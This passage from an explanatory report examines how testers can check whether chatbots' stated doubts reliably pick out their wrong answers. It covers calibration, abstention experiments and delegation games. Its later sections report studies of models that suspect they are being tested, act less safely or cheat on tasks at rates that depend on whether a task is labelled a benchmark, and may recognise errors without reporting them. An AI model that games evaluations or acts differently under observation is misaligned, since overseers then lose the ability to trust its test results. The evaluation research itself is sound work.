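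This forecaster finds out each evening whether it rained. A chatbot taking a test usually gets no feedback between questions, but its developers see the results and use them when they rescale the model's confidence to fit its past accuracy. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which calibration and discrimination were only weakly correlated. A good calibration record is therefore weak evidence that a source's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

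### Comparing sources of different accuracy

AUROC measures discrimination directly, but it tends to be higher for sources that are better at the task. Fleming and Lau recommend meta-d′, which corrects for this.

Suppose every question has two possible answers, and a source has noisy evidence about which is right. The quantity d′ is the distance between the average evidence for each answer, relative to the size of the noise. A source with no bias towards either answer is right 69% of the time if its d′ is 1, and 84% of the time if its d′ is 2. If it judged itself ideally, with more confidence when its evidence was stronger, its AUROC would be about 0.66 with a d′ of 1 and about 0.80 with a d′ of 2. The AUROCs would differ even though both sources judged themselves equally well given their evidence.

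A source that is right 84% of the time but has an AUROC of only 0.70 has a meta-d′ of about 1.3, because an ideal self-judge could match that AUROC with a d′ of about 1.3. Dividing this by the source's actual d′ of 2 gives about 0.63, so the source fails to use over a third of its information. A source that is right 69% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.66 uses all of its information.

This ratio helps a developer tell whether a new model judges itself better than the old one or is just more accurate. The error rates for flagged and unflagged answers are more useful to users, because a source that makes perfect use of poor evidence may still fail to flag most of its errors. The calculation also assumes a choice between two answers, so it doesn't fit an open question such as when a bridge opened.

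### Ruling out simpler explanations

A source can have a good record for a reason that won't apply to the next question. Suppose 25 of B's 100 questions were about obscure bridges, B got 15 of those wrong, and it flagged all 25 as doubtful because the bridges were obscure. This would produce exactly the record B has, even though the flags don't depend on what B remembers.

To find out, testers could give B 100 questions about equally obscure bridges. If B flags all its answers, the flags can't help anyone find the errors. If its flags depend on its memory, it will leave many of the right answers unflagged. More generally, testers can build a predictor that uses only the question, group the questions it rates as equally hard, and check whether the flags still fall mostly on errors within each group. Flags that fail this test may still be useful, but an outside monitor could provide them just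 as well.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, ran a similar test on a model's decisions not to answer. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability it assigned to its choice. Then they repeated the questions with declining to answer as a fifth option. The model's confidence in the first round was about ten times as strong a predictor of whether it would decline as the question's difficulty or topic. They measured difficulty by how often GPT-4o answered correctly over 20 runs with the options shuffled.

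So GPT-4o's choices about which questions to decline reflected more than how hard the questions were for it on average, but they were still a poor guide to its errors. It declined 57% of the questions, yet its accuracy on the rest was only 69%, compared with 64% when it had to answer everything. If its preferred answers were the same both times, it declined 63% of the questions it would have got wrong and 53% of those it would have got right, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, compared with 6 for B. The estimate is rough because the model's preferred answer changed on 18% of the questions. The prompt also encouraged it to decline by falsely warning that some questions might have no right answer.

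Testers can also check whether a model's doubt depends on its memory by changing that memory. They could take 200 bridges whose dates the model gets wrong and doubts, then teach it the correct dates for half of them. If its doubt fades only for that half, the doubt depends on what the model has learned. If the doubt persists for all 200, the model may be reacting to the bridges' obscurity. If it fades for all 200, the training has probably just made the model more confident in general. Teaching the model false dates should reduce its doubt in the same way, so passing this test doesn't show that the model's memory is correct.

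Testers shouldn't assume that a model's reports will stay accurate after an update changes its behaviour. In the experiment on fictional characters' preferences, Atkinson and colleagues also trained smaller versions of Qwen, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. These learned to make the right choices, but their descriptions of the preferences were somewhat opposed to their choices. If doubt behaves similarly, a model with a good record before an update could report misleading doubts afterwards.

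Testers need to check a model's reports of doubt on whole subjects left out of its training. Otherwise, the model might learn a list of topics on which it does badly, flag every question about them, and still do well when tested on new questions about the same topics. Testers should also report the results for each subject, because an average could hide one in which the model's answers are no more reliable when it expresses no doubt. The earlier results on trained confidence suggest that some of the skill carries over to new subjects, though less than users would need.

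Testers could check how pressure not to hedge affects B's flags by telling it that users dislike hedging, then asking it the same 100 questions. Suppose it now flags 10 answers instead of 25. If 9 of the 10 are wrong, B's threshold for flagging has risen, but its flags still pick out wrong answers. If only 2 are wrong, the flags are no better than random. The error rate among unflagged answers rises from 7% to 12% in the first case and 20% in the second, so users who rely on unflagged answers are worse off in both. Lowering the threshold would help only if B can still tell which answers are doubtful.

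A harmless change in a prompt's wording can greatly affect how often a model declines to answer. Kumaran and colleagues told models to decline whenever their confidence was below a certain level. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which declined fewer than 5% of questions until the required level reached 80%. Most of the 20 paraphrases they tried worked much better. A user who phrases a request the wrong way might get no warnings, so testers should vary the wording and report the worst results along with the best.

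### Doubt that guides choices

A model can learn when people tend to say "I'm not sure" by training on text. It is harder to pass a test in which the model has to act on its doubt and does better only if the doubt is accurate. Psychologists developed tests like this for animals, which can't describe their uncertainty.

In 1995, J. David Smith and colleagues trained a dolphin to make one response to a tone of 2,100 hertz and another to any lower tone. A third response let it skip to an easier trial. The dolphin mostly skipped when the tone was just below 2,100 hertz, where it found the difference hardest to hear. Critics replied that it could have learned that tones in this range rarely earned a reward, without monitoring its own uncertainty. An AI system could likewise learn to flag every question about an obscure bridge without monitoring its uncertainty about the answer.

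Robert Hampton's 2001 experiment with two rhesus monkeys was harder to explain this way. Each monkey saw a picture and then, after a delay, chose whether to take a memory test. Passing the test earned a favourite food, failing earned nothing, and declining earned a less tasty pellet. The monkeys had to choose before the test pictures appeared, so they couldn't judge how hard the test looked. Both monkeys were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on trials where they had no choice, and they usually declined when Hampton had shown them no picture.

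Without the compulsory trials, we would know how well the monkeys did on the tests they accepted but not whether they would have done worse on the ones they declined. Similarly, when a chatbot leaves many factual questions unanswered, we don't know whether it would have done worse on those than on the ones it answered.

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted this idea for language models. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers each question or passes it to a teammate whose past results it has seen, and the goal is to get as many right answers for the team as possible. Ackerman had already asked the model every question, so these earlier answers served the same purpose as Hampton's compulsory trials. A model that can recognise its weak answers should delegate the questions it got wrong before.

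Ackerman tested 17 models on four sets of questions, covering science and general knowledge in multiple-choice and short-answer form. The analysis controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as topic and length. Many models tended to keep the questions they got right, but few did so on all four sets. The correlation was never above 0.3. When Ackerman instead compared the models' choices with how evenly they spread their probabilities over the possible answers, the best correlation was nearly 0.5. So part of the problem is that the models' uncertainty poorly predicts their errors.

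The models also misread the cues in the questions. Several passed on questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. OpenAI's models were nearly always too reluctant to pass, and some models kept answering even when the teammate's record was perfect. A model that is this reluctant to pass might have an accurate sense of doubt that rarely affects what it does.

The team's score is the most informative result for a user. A model with useful doubts should answer the questions it knows and pass the rest to its teammate, so that the team scores higher than either member would alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved this, on two sets of questions, by 5 and 9 percentage points. Most teams would have done better if their stronger member had answered everything. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and the newer ones generally did better, so today's models may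 well score higher.

In Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, the model sees a question again without its earlier answer, is told that the answer was wrong, and has to give a different one. To succeed, it needs to know what it would have said. After Ackerman allowed for changes that would have happened anyway, the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Models that did well on this test didn't always do well at delegating, which suggests that knowing what one would answer and knowing whether to trust that answer are different skills.

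These games show that doubt correlates with choices, but not that it causes them. Kumaran and colleagues tested for causation by changing Gemma's internal activity. They measured the difference between its activity on 25 questions it had answered confidently and 25 it had answered hesitantly, all correctly, and added that difference to its activity on new questions. Gemma declined 7% of the questions when they shifted its activity towards confidence, and 66.5% when they shifted it towards hesitancy. They defined "hesitantly" partly by how close the model came to declining, so they may have changed its general tendency to decline as well as its confidence. They attribute about two-thirds of the effect to confidence and a quarter to a change in how the model acted on it.

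Gemma's doubts seem to affect whether it answers, but they didn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones well. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59% when it declined two-thirds of them and 54% when it answered nearly all of them. A model can therefore act on its doubts even when they give users little help in judging which answers to trust.

### When a model suspects a test

All this evidence assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does with users, but recent models often suspect that they are being tested. When the UK's AI Security Institute examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

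This figure doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real use. If it had the same suspicion in 96% of ordinary conversations, that suspicion would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and couldn't make it behave differently in tests than in real use. Evaluators can also make tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four earlier models act as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory, and the models couldn't reliably tell the transcripts from real use.

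A model can also notice a test without acting differently. cheema (2026) makes this distinction when discussing Anthropic's audits in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's pipeline found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. The direction of the change matters for reports of doubt, because a test record overstates their reliability if the model hedges more carefully in tests than in ordinary use, and understates it if the model hedges less carefully.

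The evidence of changes in both directions concerns safety and cheating rather than doubt. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that six models behaved less safely in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results if the description was correct and worsened them if it was wrong.

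On the other hand, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time after reading an added line identifying the task as part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative. They may be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's results, because the added line also gave the model a good idea of what the benchmark measured.

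Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage after every answer is a bad way to study its doubts if the concern is that it can guess the purpose of the test. Testers could instead hide factual questions inside ordinary requests, such as drafting a leaflet about local bridges, and count the warnings that the model gives unprompted. They could also repeat the questions with different false descriptions of the test, calling it a test of caution in one version and of helpfulness in another. If the model gives warnings on the same answers each time, its suspicions about the test matter less.

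A model that passes a test of whether it flags its errors has at least shown that it can distinguish some of them from its right answers. Mahran (2026) argues in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that behavioural tests can show that a model draws a distinction, but can't show that it is unable to draw it unless the model cooperates. A model that doesn't flag its errors in a test may therefore be unable to recognise them, or may recognise them but not report them. If it does flag them, we still need to find out whether it also does so for its users.

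### Evidence from real use

Before releasing a model, a developer can test it under conditions closer to real use by replaying old conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, removed the last reply, and had the new model write its own. The new model suspected it was being tested about as often as models do in real use, and much less often than in ordinary evaluations.

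Williams and colleagues used the replies to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways. Where the rate changed by at least half from the previous model, the forecasts usually got the direction right. Across all 20, however, they were no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. The worst forecast was for a form of cheating that was 21 times as common as predicted, mainly because the replay didn't reproduce real conditions closely enough.

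Developers could test reports of doubt the same way, by replaying users' factual questions and looking up the answers. But if a forecast were off by a factor of 21, the error rate among unflagged answers would be 21% instead of the expected 1%. The replayed conversations also excluded business customers' conversations and any with attached files, so a hospital couldn't assume the results applied to its own records.

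The remaining option is to check answers after release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during use, and audits for hidden problems. Mistaken confidence is harder to monitor than most kinds of misbehaviour, because a wrong date stated confidently looks the same as a right one until someone looks it up.

User complaints won't be enough. If B's users check only the answers it flags, they will find 15 errors and conclude that B catches all its mistakes. The other 5 will be found only if someone also checks a random sample of unflagged answers. As with the earlier samples, it would take about 300 of these answers without an error to support a limit of 1% on their error rate.

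Suppose tests before release found an error rate of 1% among unflagged answers, and a large random check after release finds 7%. The chatbot may be behaving differently with users, or the users may be asking harder questions than the testers did. The developer could put the users' questions to the chatbot in the format of the original test. If the rate stays at 7%, the questions probably explain the difference. If it drops to 1%, the chatbot is probably flagging or answering more carefully in tests than it does for its users, and those test results can't justify relying on its unflagged answers.
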